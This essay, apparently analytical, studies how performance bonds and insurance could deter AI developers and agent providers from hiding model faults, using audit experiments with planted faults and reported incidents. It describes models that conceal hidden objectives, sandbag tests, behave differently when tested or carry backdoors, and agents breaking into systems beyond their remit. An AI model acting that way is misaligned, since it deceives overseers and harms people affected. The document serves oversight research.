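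Restricting an agent's tools does not limit what it tells people. On τ³-bench, the check with better records still missed 110 runs with a breach. To catch 81 of them, the verifier would have needed to determine whether the agent's statements to the customer had any basis in information from the customer or the tools. A customer-service agent has to talk to customers, so the only remedy is a verifier that can judge ordinary language, which would be less predictable than a fixed rule.

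### One reserve behind many sessions

A provider may run thousands of sessions at once with a single reserve behind all of them. A reserve that deters one violation may not deter several, as with the firm that committed ten violations under one bond. This can happen even if a single detection forfeits the entire reserve, as the table assumes. In the table, the provider commits violations in several sessions before anyone files a claim, and each violation gains it 10 and has an independent 10% chance of detection.

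| Violations at once | Total gain | Chance of at least one detection | Expected forfeiture from a reserve of 200 | Smallest reserve that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 65% | 130 | 154 |
| 20 | 200 | 88% | 176 | 228 |
| 100 | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 200 | 1,000 |

Violating in 17 or more sessions is profitable. This matters for AI agents because one decision, such as releasing an untested update, can affect every session on the same day. The reserve must therefore at least equal the total gain from all the sessions the provider could exploit before it has to pay.

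Sharing a reserve can still save a lot of money. Separate bonds for twenty sessions would total 2,000, whereas a shared reserve needs only 228 if one detection forfeits all of it. But one false flag would then cost an honest provider the whole reserve.

Verifiable Agent Insurance instead pays a fixed sum per breach. To deter a single violation in this example, the payout has to be 100, so a reserve of 200 covers two payouts. If the provider violates in twenty sessions, users detect two violations on average, but sometimes they detect more and the reserve runs out. The provider's expected loss is therefore about 149, less than its gain of 200. Later claimants have to wait for someone to add money, which the provider isn't obliged to do. Users can look up the reserve on the blockchain before they start, but they can't tell how many breaches other users are about to report.

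Limiting the number of sessions would solve this. Baxi proposes a ceiling on the total penalties an agent could owe under all its current contracts. The ceiling depends on the agent's scores in robustness tests and falls as the results get older. To deter violations, it must also be no higher than the reserve. With 200 on deposit and a penalty of 100, the provider could run two sessions at a time. That is very restrictive, and a provider with thousands of simultaneous sessions would need a lot of collateral when detection is poor.

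A provider that knows a reliable way to trigger a breach can also take back its own reserve by posing as a user, triggering the breach repeatedly and collecting the payouts before real users file claims. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that anyone could see the empty reserve, so the trick would work only once and would damage the provider's reputation.

The trick costs the provider almost nothing because the claimant receives the whole payout. If claimants received a fifth and the rest went to a third party, emptying a reserve of 200 would cost the provider 160. But smaller rewards would give users less reason to check for violations and make it easier for the provider to pay them not to file. A provider facing a loss of 100 could offer 50 to a user who would receive only 20 for filing, leaving both better off. Requiring providers to refill the reserve before opening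 any new session would avoid this trade-off, but it would not help users whose sessions were already running.

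## How often audits find hidden faults in AI models

The record of an agent's actions can show that it emailed the wrong person, but not what the underlying model would do in a new situation. A model may have a hidden fault, meaning a dangerous property that ordinary use and testing don't reveal. For example, it might sabotage code only for certain customers, or underperform on purpose in tests of dangerous skills.

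Few companies develop frontier models (the most capable ones), so a regulator could plausibly audit every major release. The audit probability, a, would then be 1, and the detection probability, p, would depend mainly on the audit's sensitivity, d. Nobody seems to have measured d for faults that arise naturally in frontier models. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a fault in a model and test whether auditors find it.

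### Which faults a bond can influence

A developer may conceal a fault it knows about, miss one that proper testing would have found, or miss one that nobody could find with current methods.

A bond can deter concealment in the ordinary way. The gain, G, is what the developer earns by releasing the model without fixing the fault. Internal emails or test results may later show that the developer knew about the fault.

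A bond can also deter neglect. In this case, G is the time and money the developer saves by skipping tests. The regulator can take the bond for the skipped test itself, as with the substandard chemical tank. Checking whether a developer ran a test is much easier than checking whether its model is safe.

No bond can make a developer find a fault that current methods can't detect. Forfeiting the bond over such a fault would penalize the developer for bad luck, since there is no violation to deter. It might still make developers more cautious about releasing models, or lead them to pay for research into better tests.

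A bond that is forfeited only for concealment could make matters worse by discouraging testing, because a developer that doesn't test has nothing to conceal. Suppose a $1 million test has a 20% chance of revealing a fault that would cost $50 million to fix. Skipping the test saves the developer $11 million on average and leaves it unaware of the fault, if there is one. So the developer must also forfeit the bond for skipping required tests. The regulator should list those tests before the release, since a fault often looks obvious once somebody has found it.

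### Experiments with planted faults

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective.

Automated agents did worse on the same model. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, let an agent chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal calculations. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The last two abilities were key to success, so an outside auditor limited to chatting would probably have done worse. The researchers also used this model while developing the agent,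 so the rates may be lower on other models.

Later studies used more models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors had to pick out models that hid their abilities during tests. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch models that sabotaged the company's work without trying to hide it.

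AuditBench is a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Asking the models directly rarely reveals the behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this collection to test a small new add-on, trained on models with known behaviours, that gets a model to describe what it has learned to do.

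| Study | Models | Planted faults found | Sound models wrongly flagged | Effect of more access or help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 5 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | Auditors classified 2 of the 5 models correctly, up from 1, once they could train them |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | The automated agent found only 1 of 3 without a human |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | 35.5% by chat alone | No sound models | 58.0% with the best tool |
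| Shenoy and colleagues | The same 56 | 59% with the add-on | No sound models | 53% with the next-best tool in their comparison |

The first two studies gave opposite results, probably because their tasks were very different. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs sometimes wrote down what they were planning. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a separate team designed the models to defeat the auditors, and gave the sound ones harmless oddities that looked suspicious. The auditors flagged sound models more often than faulty ones, so d − f was negative. If a regulator relied on such audits, a developer would be more likely to lose its bond for a sound model than for a faulty one.

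Both games were too small to give reliable rates. At 95% confidence, finding all three saboteurs implies only that the audit catches at least 37% of saboteurs, and flagging neither of the two sound models implies only that it wrongly flags at most 78% of sound models. Treutlein and colleagues were also testing their own employer's procedure, and one of them was the auditor.

AuditBench gives steadier averages, but success is easier there than in a real audit. The auditor, an AI agent, submits ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any is right. Every model has a planted fault, so the agent never has to decide whether a fault exists, and on a sound model it would presumably submit ten wrong guesses. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might find more.

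Detection rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the fault. Using only chat, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. This variation makes repeating an audit less useful than the average rate suggests. The average for these two faults is 60%, and if every attempt had that chance of success, two independent audits would find a fault 84% of the time. At the actual rates, they would find it about 73% of the time, because the second audit would usually miss a fault that the first one missed.

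### What access and effort add

Better tools make some faults much easier to find. One of the planted behaviours in AuditBench is a bias against AI regulation. In one version of the model, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, 8 with a tool that picks out recognisable concepts in the model's internal calculations, and 15 with a tool that automatically tries many varied prompts.

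The best tools overall did not examine the model's internals, but they needed more control over its inputs than an ordinary chat window gives. Some tools made the agent worse by sending it after false leads. On the group of models that was hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on did better than other tools on average, but it is only one point ahead of the best existing tool, which scores 58.0% in the current AuditBench figures.

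Developers do not all give outside auditors the same access. When the UK AI Security Institute tested four frontier models, its researchers could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). If a developer with a bond at stake can restrict an auditor's access, it can lower the probability of detection, p, without breaking any rule. The bond's terms should therefore specify the auditor's access.

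Whether an audit finds a fault also depends partly on how many trials the auditor can afford to run. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes automated tests that reproduced, in a different model, four steps of the misbehaviour behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Some steps took many more trials to reproduce than others, and one accounted for most of the computation. The testers already knew what they were looking for, which an auditor usually doesn't. For example, if a fault appears in one trial out of 1,000, an auditor who runs 100 trials has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while one who runs 3,000 has a 95% chance.

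### False flags

Few of these studies measured how often an audit would flag a sound model, although setting a bond requires that rate as much as the sensitivity. Shenoy and colleagues came close to measuring it. With their add-on, the two faulty models from Taylor and colleagues' game described themselves as underperforming in some way in 33.0% of their answers, while AuditBench models with no such fault gave similar descriptions in 15.8% of theirs.

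These percentages are shares of answers, not of models. An auditor who asked several hundred questions could easily tell a rate of 33% from one of 16%, but would also need to know the normal rate for a sound model from that developer. The comparison models don't provide that rate, because each had a different planted fault.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how a false-flag rate can change from one developer to another. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The study's detector compares a model's internal numbers before and after additional training, so the auditor needs a copy of the model. The detector flagged every planted backdoor in several small models, but when the researchers changed their training method, it also flagged two of six clean models.

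A correction reduced this to none of six while still catching the backdoors. The researchers found the problem only because they tried a different training method. A developer that trains its models in an unusual way could lose its bond because of a detector error, even if the detector had worked perfectly on every other developer's models.

### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

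Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the faults they planted may differ from those that develop over the whole of training. They planted each fault with a short burst of extra training, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model. Faults that develop over the whole of training may be more spread out.

Shenoy and colleagues' results support this. Models with the add-on described two planted behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers had introduced the behaviour after training the add-on, but in 8% and 10% when it was already in the starting model. In another test, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours planted in a reconstruction of Marks and colleagues' model, but never the objective behind them. An auditor might similarly find several symptoms of a natural fault without recognising the cause.

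There are also reasons to think planted faults are harder to find than accidental ones. The AuditBench researchers trained their models not to confess, whereas a model with an accidental fault may readily describe it. Taylor and colleagues similarly say that, unlike their own models, a model that had accidentally learned to underperform might reason about it in writing, where an auditor could read it.

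Some planted faults may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models before using them, and only seven clearly showed their documented fault. Among other criteria, the fault had to appear in more than half of the responses to prompts meant to bring it out. The study's method worked on all seven. An auditor who missed the fault in one of the other six might not have made a mistake.

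Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low rate of bad behaviour in an audit does not guarantee a low rate in use. Sensitivity in these experiments ranged from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the fault, the tools and the effort. The experiments don't show whether sensitivity to natural faults in frontier models would fall within that range, or where.

### From failure to disclosure

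A developer loses its bond only if somebody both catches a fault and reports it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a theoretical study, treats these as separate steps. It assumes that an auditor reports, on average, 60%, 90% or all of the faults it catches, depending on how independent it is, and it gives no credit to a developer that reviews itself. At the lowest of these assumed rates, an auditor that found 58% of faults would report 60% of those, giving a p of only 35%.

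In 2026, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find a breach by one of its agents and at least another 29 to report it. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on government documents. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after looking back through billions of agent runs. It told the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox that staff didn't read until the next day. The prime minister made the breach public on 23 September, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* describes.

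The attack on Hugging Face came to light much faster. It took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It made this public later that month.

Google's Gemini also entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a regional Ukrainian news report. The incident became public by late September, at most about five months later, but a single regional report is weak evidence.

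Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems. The Medicare agency apparently noticed nothing, and learned of the breach only because OpenAI searched its records and reported it. If reporting the breach had meant forfeiting a large bond, OpenAI would have had less reason to search or to report. A regulator could reduce this problem by returning part of the bond to a developer that reports a failure promptly. It would also have to hold the bond long enough for failures to be discovered, since nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach two months after it happened. A slow leak from a well can similarly outlast the operator's bond.

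We can't infer the number of undiscovered failures from the number of known ones alone. We would expect three known failures if there were three in total and p, the probability of detecting each one, was 1, or if there were 60 and p was 0.05. Recent failures are especially likely to be missing from the count, so a few months without known failures are weak evidence that none occurred.

Two separate searches could give a rough estimate of the total number of failures. Suppose outsiders found ten and a developer's own review found ten, with five in common. The standard estimate of the total is 10 × 10/5 = 20, which leaves five still unknown. This assumes that the two searches are independent, but a failure that leaves few traces is hard for anyone to find, so the real total would probably be higher. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known number of faults, although these may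 not resemble the faults that matter.

### Paying auditors for what they catch

An audit's sensitivity also depends on whether the auditor has a reason to invest in good methods. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this in a theoretical model of a regulatory market, where the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to check that the companies meet them. The model uses no data on real regulators.

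A regulator in the model can be careful or careless. Being careful costs it 1 unit and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless regulator catches nobody. Companies can see which kind they have before deciding how to behave. If the threat of detection is strong enough, they behave safely under a careful regulator and unsafely under a careless one. The table shows the regulator's profit in that case if the government pays 1.2 units.

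| How the government pays | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the first scheme, a careful regulator deters every violation and so never earns a reward. Regulators learn to be careless, and companies go back to being unsafe. A larger reward wouldn't help, because a careful regulator would still have nobody to catch. An auditor of AI agents who depends on rewards for income faces the same difficulty.

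The second scheme pays for deterrence itself. Bova and colleagues recommend it because it works in their model if the payment exceeds the cost of being careful. They add that rewards for catching violations could tempt regulators to invent or exaggerate them, a danger that Polinsky and Shavell also found with inspectors.

However, the second scheme requires the government to find out when a regulator has missed something, and the payoffs in the model assume that it always does. Suppose instead that it finds out with probability q. A careless regulator then keeps its payment of g with probability 1 − q, so being careful is worthwhile only if

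gq > 1, or equivalently g > 1/q.

The payment now works like a bond posted by the regulator, and it must likewise grow as detection gets worse. If the government discovers one miss in ten, it has to pay each regulator more than ten times the cost of a careful audit. If nobody else can find the fault either, q is close to zero and no affordable payment would be enough.

The model also leaves out false positives. A regulator that loses its payment for missing an unsafe company, but loses nothing for accusing a safe one, has a strong incentive to flag any AI model it is unsure about. Competition could instead discourage flagging, since Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to regulators they think will be lenient.

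A government could test its regulators by giving them some models with planted faults and some without, and basing their pay on both missed faults and false alarms. It would learn about misses within weeks instead of years, but only for the kinds of fault it knows how to plant.

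## How large a bond a hidden fault requires

Suppose a developer can save $20 million by skipping the tests for hidden faults before it releases a model. The model has a 2% chance of containing a fault at release if the developer runs the tests and fixes what it finds, and a 10% chance if it skips them. An auditor examines every release, and the developer loses its bond if the auditor reports a fault. These figures and all later ones for this developer are illustrative.

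### Punishing faults instead of skipped tests

Even with a perfect audit, this developer would lose its bond only 10% of the time if it skipped the tests, because the untested model is sound the other 90%. A careful developer would still lose its bond 2% of the time. Skipping the tests therefore raises the chance of forfeiture by only 8 percentage points, so the bond has to be at least $20 million/0.08, or $250 million.

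Real audits miss faults and flag sound models. If a model has a fault with probability q, the chance of forfeiture is

qd + (1 − q)f = f + q(d − f).

Let u be the rise in q from skipping the tests, which is 0.08 for this developer. The chance of forfeiture rises by u(d − f), so the deterrence condition becomes

B ≥ G/(u(d − f)).

| Audit | Smallest bond | Careful developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
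| d = 1, f = 0 | $250 million | $5 million |
| d = 0.4, f = 0 | $625 million | $5 million |
| d = 0.4, f = 5% | $714 million | $41 million |

Polinsky and Shavell find the same effect with fines, where an extra percentage point of wrongful convictions weakens deterrence as much as an extra point of wrongful acquittals. When detection is poor, ignoring false alarms can make the penalty far too low. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) describes a test for manipulated sensor data with a 5% false-alarm rate and, in one of the reported results, a 7.7% detection rate. Manipulation then raises the chance of a penalty by only 2.7 percentage points, so the penalty would have to be 37 times the gain. Ignoring the false alarms would put it at 13 times.

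About $6 million of the careful developer's $41 million expected loss comes from faults that its own tests missed, and $35 million comes from false flags. That loss is twice what the tests cost. The bond also costs the developer $36 million a year at a carrying cost of 5%. A developer that expects to earn less from the model than these costs combined would fail the participation condition and drop the project, even if it would have done everything right.

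A second, more thorough check of every flagged model would help a lot. If it confirmed 95% of the real faults and cleared 90% of the sound models it examined, the two checks together would have a sensitivity of 0.38 and a false-flag rate of 0.5%. The bond would fall to $667 million and the careful developer's expected loss to about $8 million. Even an expensive second check would add little to the average cost of auditing a careful developer's model, because fewer than one in ten of those models would need it.

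Polinsky and Shavell mention another remedy, a subsidy for taking part in the activity. If every developer is careful, forfeitures average $41 million per developer, so the regulator could return them in equal shares, leaving careful developers no worse off on average. This weakens deterrence slightly, because each developer gets back part of what it forfeits. With five developers that part is a fifth, so the bond would have to be a quarter larger to compensate. A falsely flagged developer would also have to survive losing the whole bond at once.

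The bond could be far smaller if the developer forfeited it for the skipped tests themselves. If an inspector notices missing tests 90% of the time, a bond of about $22 million is enough. But an inspector who can confirm that the developer ran the tests may not be able to tell whether it ran them well. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a factory that must install a scrubber to clean its exhaust. A regulator can easily see whether the scrubber is there but not whether the factory maintains it, so a penalty for missing scrubbers gives the factory too little reason to maintain them. A penalty for the pollution itself encourages both installation and maintenance. A regulator could combine a small bond for skipped tests with a larger one for faults, but this would tie up more money.

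### When the developer can do some of the testing

The $625 million bond leaves the developer indifferent between running all the tests and running none. But the developer could also run only a few, or give its staff less time to look into odd results, so the regulator needs the bond to affect every decision about how much to spend.

Let x be the developer's spending on safety and q(x) the chance of a fault after that spending. The average cost to society, counting both testing and harm, is x + q(x)H. It is lowest when one more dollar of testing would prevent exactly one dollar of harm:

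−q′(x)H = 1.

If the auditor finds a fault with probability p and never flags a sound model, the developer's own average cost is x + q(x)pB. It stops spending when

−q′(x)pB = 1.

The developer therefore spends the right amount if pB = H, so the bond should be H/p. With false flags, the same derivation gives H/(d − f) when the auditor checks every model.

Suppose the chance of a fault is q(x) = 0.1e^(−x/12.4), where x is spending on testing in millions of dollars. Each extra $12.4 million of testing then cuts the chance of a fault by about 63%, and $20 million cuts it from 10% to 2%, as before. Suppose also that a fault does $2.5 billion of harm, d is 0.4 and there are no false flags.

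| Bond | What the developer spends on tests | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 10% |
| $625 million | $8.7 million | 5% |
| $1.55 billion | $20 million | 2% |
| $6.25 billion (H/p) | $37 million | 0.5% |

With a $625 million bond, the developer does less than half of the intended testing. The first few tests remove a lot of risk for their cost, so the developer runs those and accepts the risk of skipping the rest. Getting it to spend the full $20 million on testing requires a bond two and a half times as large.

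The harm-based bond is much larger still, and false flags increase it further. With f at 5%, it rises to $7.1 billion, and a developer that did all $37 million of testing would still forfeit about $370 million on average. Few developers would accept those terms. Where the regulator can describe good testing in enough detail to inspect it, rules about tests look like a better way to get developers to do most of the testing.

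### When the developer knows its own detection rate

A developer usually knows more than the regulator about how easy its faults are to find. It knows how much access the auditor will have, what its own staff found and how the model behaves when it seems to recognise a test. Suppose the probability of detecting a fault, p, is 0.1 for some developers and 0.7 for others, and only the developer knows which value applies to it.

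If the regulator sets the bond using the average of the two, 0.4, the bond is 2.5G. A violator with a p of 0.1 expects to lose only 0.25G, so the violation is still profitable. The bond deters a developer with a p of 0.7, but 1.43G would have been enough for that. To deter both kinds of developer, the bond has to be 10G.

With a gain of $20 million and a carrying cost of 5%, raising the bond from 1.43G to 10G costs each honest developer about $8.6 million more a year. *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals* reaches a related conclusion about ordinary penalties. If the authorities can't tell in advance who will be hard to catch, the highest possible penalty may no longer be best.

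The developer acts on its own estimate of p, which may also be wrong. *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension* finds that such mistakes can justify lower penalties and more enforcement. One reason is that a small error about p, by either the regulator or the developer, matters more when p is low.

A regulator could set a default bond of 10G and accept a smaller one from any developer that lets it measure p. Most developers with a high p would probably agree to this, and those with a low p would gain little from it.

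### Estimating p from trials

To measure p, a third party could test the auditor on copies of the developer's model, some with planted faults. Suppose the auditor finds three of four planted faults. The natural estimate of p is 0.75, which gives a bond of 1.33G. But that bond is too small if the true p is even slightly below 0.75, and four trials are too few to rule that out.

A more cautious regulator could use the lowest p that is reasonably consistent with the result. The chance of finding at least three faults out of four is

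4p³(1 − p) + p⁴,

which equals 5% when p is about 0.25. This is the 95% lower bound, and it gives a bond of about 4G. The same success rate in a larger trial supports a much smaller bond.

| Planted faults found | 95% lower bound on p | Bond |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 4.0G |
| 30 of 40 | 0.61 | 1.6G |
| 300 of 400 | 0.71 | 1.4G |

For a $20 million gain, increasing the number of trials from four to 40 cuts the bond by about $48 million and saves the developer $2.4 million a year. Increasing it from 40 to 400 saves only about $0.2 million more a year. The first increase is worth paying for if each extra trial costs less than about $65,000, even if the results are valid for only one year.

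The auditor also needs trials on sound models, because deterrence depends on d − f. If the auditor flags none of four sound models, the false-flag rate f could still be as high as 53% at the same level of confidence. Subtracting that from 0.25 gives a negative number, so four trials of each kind are too few to justify a bond of any size. If the auditor finds 30 of 40 faults and flags none of 40 sound models, f is at most about 7%, d − f is at least 0.54, and the bond is about 1.9G.

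These bounds account only for chance variation in the trials. If natural faults are half as likely to be found as planted ones, the bond should be twice as large, and more trials with planted faults won't reveal that difference.

The developer also has a reason to distort the trials. It wants the auditor to find the planted faults, since that lowers the bond, but not the real ones. It could give the auditor excellent access during the trials and much worse access afterwards. The regulator could prevent this by mixing the trials in with the real audits, so that the developer's staff don't know which they are helping with.

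### Paying to avoid detection

So far p has not depended on the size of the bond. But a developer with more to lose will spend more on hiding a violation. It might restrict the auditor's access, keep fewer records or train the model to behave well on the tests it expects the auditor to run. Malik (1990) showed in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* that when offenders can pay to lower their chance of getting caught, the highest possible fine is not necessarily best.

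As an illustration, suppose that spending x on concealment cuts the detection probability from p₀ to p₀e^(−x/s). Here s measures how expensive concealment is, since the developer has to spend s to cut the probability by about 63%. A violator chooses x to minimise the total of its concealment costs and its expected forfeiture:

x + p₀e^(−x/s)B.

Setting the derivative to zero gives p₀e^(−x/s)B = s. The best spending on concealment is therefore x = s ln(p₀B/s), and the expected forfeiture that remains is s. This applies if p₀B is greater than s. With a smaller bond, concealment isn't worth paying for. The total cost of violating is

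s(1 + ln(p₀B/s)),

which rises only with the logarithm of the bond. Setting it equal to G gives the smallest bond that deters:

B = (s/p₀)e^(G/s − 1).

When G = 20, s = 5 and p₀ = 0.4, with money in millions of dollars, a bond of 20/0.4 = 50 would be enough without concealment. Concealment raises the required bond to about 251.

| Bond | Spending on concealment | Remaining detection probability | Profit from violating |
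|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $6.9 million | 10% | $8.1 million |
| $100 million | $10.4 million | 5% | $4.6 million |
| $200 million | $13.9 million | 2.5% | $1.1 million |
| $251 million | $15 million | 2% | None |

Every doubling of the bond adds only about $3.5 million to the cost of violating. Forfeitures also become rarer as the bond rises, even if just as many developers violate. A regulator might take the drop in forfeitures as a sign that the bond is working.

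The required bond is very sensitive to the gain. Doubling the gain to $40 million raises the bond from $251 million to about $13.7 billion. The bond is almost as sensitive to s. If hiding a fault becomes twice as expensive, raising s to 10, the bond falls from $251 million to $68 million. Doubling p₀ to 0.8 only halves the $251 million bond, to $126 million. A regulator might make concealment more expensive by requiring developers to keep test records with a third party, or by protecting employees who report what they know.

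In this illustration a larger bond always makes violations less profitable. However, Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, find that more punishment or enforcement does not necessarily deter crime, because offenders can respond by doing more to avoid punishment. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, describes conditions under which the highest possible fine is efficient, yet a harsher policy can lead to fewer arrests and sometimes more crime. Both results are theoretical and depend on how avoidance and enforcement interact.

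Concealment can also lead to more serious violations. A developer that has paid to hide one skipped test may hide several others for little extra. In a model by Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013), offenders choose both the severity of a crime and how much to spend on avoidance, and a higher fine can make a more severe crime profitable. The fine works better if it rises more steeply with severity. A bond could work the same way, with a developer forfeiting a small part for a minor fault and all of it for a dangerous one. Polinsky and Shavell recommend a similar scale when one inspection can reveal several kinds of violation, since the inspection rate has to be high enough for the worst ones anyway.

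Avoidance also weakens the case for a harm-based bond of H/p. *Economics of Liability Precaution versus Avoidance* finds that if injurers can evade liability, the expected penalty for causing harm should be less than the harm. In its model, only a negligence rule, under which injurers pay if they took too little care, is fully efficient. This is another reason to seize bonds for skipped tests where inspectors can judge the tests.

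Warning the developer about an audit makes concealment cheaper. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* studies a regulator that chooses whether to give firms notice. Suppose the regulator audits half of all models and an audit finds 80% of faults if the developer hides nothing, so p₀ is still 0.4. If the audits are a surprise, the developer has to pay for concealment on every model, and the $251 million bond is still enough. If the developer gets enough notice to hide the fault, it pays only when an audit is coming, and the bond has to be about $6.9 billion. A regulator that audits every release can't make the audits a surprise, but it can keep the choice of tests secret.

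### Violations that no bond deters

A developer can cut corners in many ways, and the bond has to deter the one that is most profitable relative to its risk. In *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, Qazi (2026) expresses this as a deterrence ratio, which divides the gain from each violation by the rise in the chance of failing an audit. Qazi works for Volt Capital, an investment firm, and wrote the paper about networks whose independent operators supply services such as storage or wireless coverage. The reasoning applies equally well to an AI developer that faces a pass-or-fail audit.

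Let g be the gain from a violation, e the rise in the chance of failing, and L the value of the future business that the developer loses if it fails. Compared with complying, the violation earns

g − e(B + L).

Complying is at least as good as violating if B + L ≥ g/e. This inequality has to hold for every available violation under all conditions the developer might face, so the largest g/e sets the requirement.

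The same expression shows that a penalty cannot deter some violations if it depends only on whether the developer passes or fails. If e is zero, the violation earns g whatever the penalty. If e is negative, it earns more than g, and a larger penalty makes it more attractive. This applies to bonds, fines and threats to future business.

The table gives illustrative ratios for the developer with audits at d = 0.4 and f = 5%.

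| Violation | Gain | Rise in the chance of failing | Deterrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip all the tests | $20 million | 2.8 points | $714 million |
| Skip only the tests for rare triggers | $2 million | 0.1 points | $2 billion |
| Train the model to look safe in audits instead of fixing its faults | $5 million | −1 point | None is high enough |

The second violation saves a tenth as much as the first but requires a bond almost three times as large. A regulator that based the bond only on the most profitable violation would set it too low.

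A $714 million bond would add about $7 million to the $5 million gain from the third violation. This could happen if auditors mistake harmless oddities in honest developers' models for faults, while a model trained for the audit has no such oddities. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game had this kind of trouble. Qazi expects audits that sample a provider's output to be especially vulnerable, because better imitation pushes e towards zero.

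Large bonds can also lead honest developers to waste money on appearances. With a $714 million bond, it would be worth spending $10 million to remove harmless oddities if that cut the chance of a false flag by two percentage points, though the model would be no safer. Qazi notes that large punishments can have this effect and rules it out by assumption in the main result.

When e is positive but small, the threat of losing future business can make up for the part of the bond that the developer can't afford. Suppose the deterrence ratio is $714 million, the developer can post only $400 million, and it values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. Failing an audit would have to cost it about $331 million in next year's profits, for instance through limits on what it may sell. This threat works badly on a developer that expects to leave the market soon, just as it does on the owner of a nearly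 dry well. Honest developers that are falsely flagged also lose that future income.

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that might lie to an insurer about which AI model they run. The smallest penalty that keeps them honest is the largest ratio of gain to detection probability. This penalty grows without limit as the probability of detection approaches zero, and Chen concludes that the remaining risk is "not financially bondable". Chen assumes that the insurer never accuses an honest company, so the ratio is Qazi's with f set to zero.

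Chen says that an insurer that can't detect a profitable lie can improve its checks, stop offering the option that companies might lie about, or accept the risk. A regulator has similar choices with hidden faults. It could refuse to let a developer release a model for uses where nobody can check for the relevant fault. It could also use more than a pass-or-fail result, which Qazi says might deter violations that a pass-or-fail result can't. For example, training records might show that a developer had trained a model to pass the audit, even if the model's behaviour in the audit didn't.

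### When a larger bond costs more than it prevents

Even if a bond can deter a violation, deterring every developer may not be worth the cost. Some developers gain more than others from cutting corners, and deterring the few who would gain a great deal would take a very large bond, which every developer would have to post.

Suppose that gains follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so small gains are common and large ones rare. A bond deters everyone whose gain is no more than pB, and the share who still violate is e^(−pB/m). If each violation does harm H and each dollar of bond costs k to hold for the year, the average total cost per developer is

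He^(−pB/m) + kB.

Another dollar of bond prevents (Hp/m)e^(−pB/m) of harm and costs k. Setting these equal gives the best size:

B = (m/p) ln(Hp/(km)).

If Hp is no more than km, even the first dollar of the bond costs at least as much as the harm it prevents, so the best bond is zero.

For example, let m be $20 million, H $200 million and k 5%. The expected harm would be $200 million if skipping tests added 8 percentage points to the chance of a fault that does $2.5 billion of harm.

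| Detection probability p | Best bond | Share who still violate | Average total cost per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $184 million | 1% | $11 million |
| 0.1 | $599 million | 5% | $40 million |
| 0.02 | $1,386 million | 25% | $119 million |
| 0.005 | $0 | 100% | $200 million |

As detection gets worse, the best bond grows at first, because the regulator needs a bigger threat to make up for rarer punishment. But each dollar of bond also deters less. When the detection probability p falls below about 1.4%, this second effect is stronger, and the best bond shrinks from its peak of almost $1.5 billion. At a p of 0.5%, the first dollar of bond prevents 5 cents of harm and costs 5 cents to hold, so the regulator might as well not ask for a bond.

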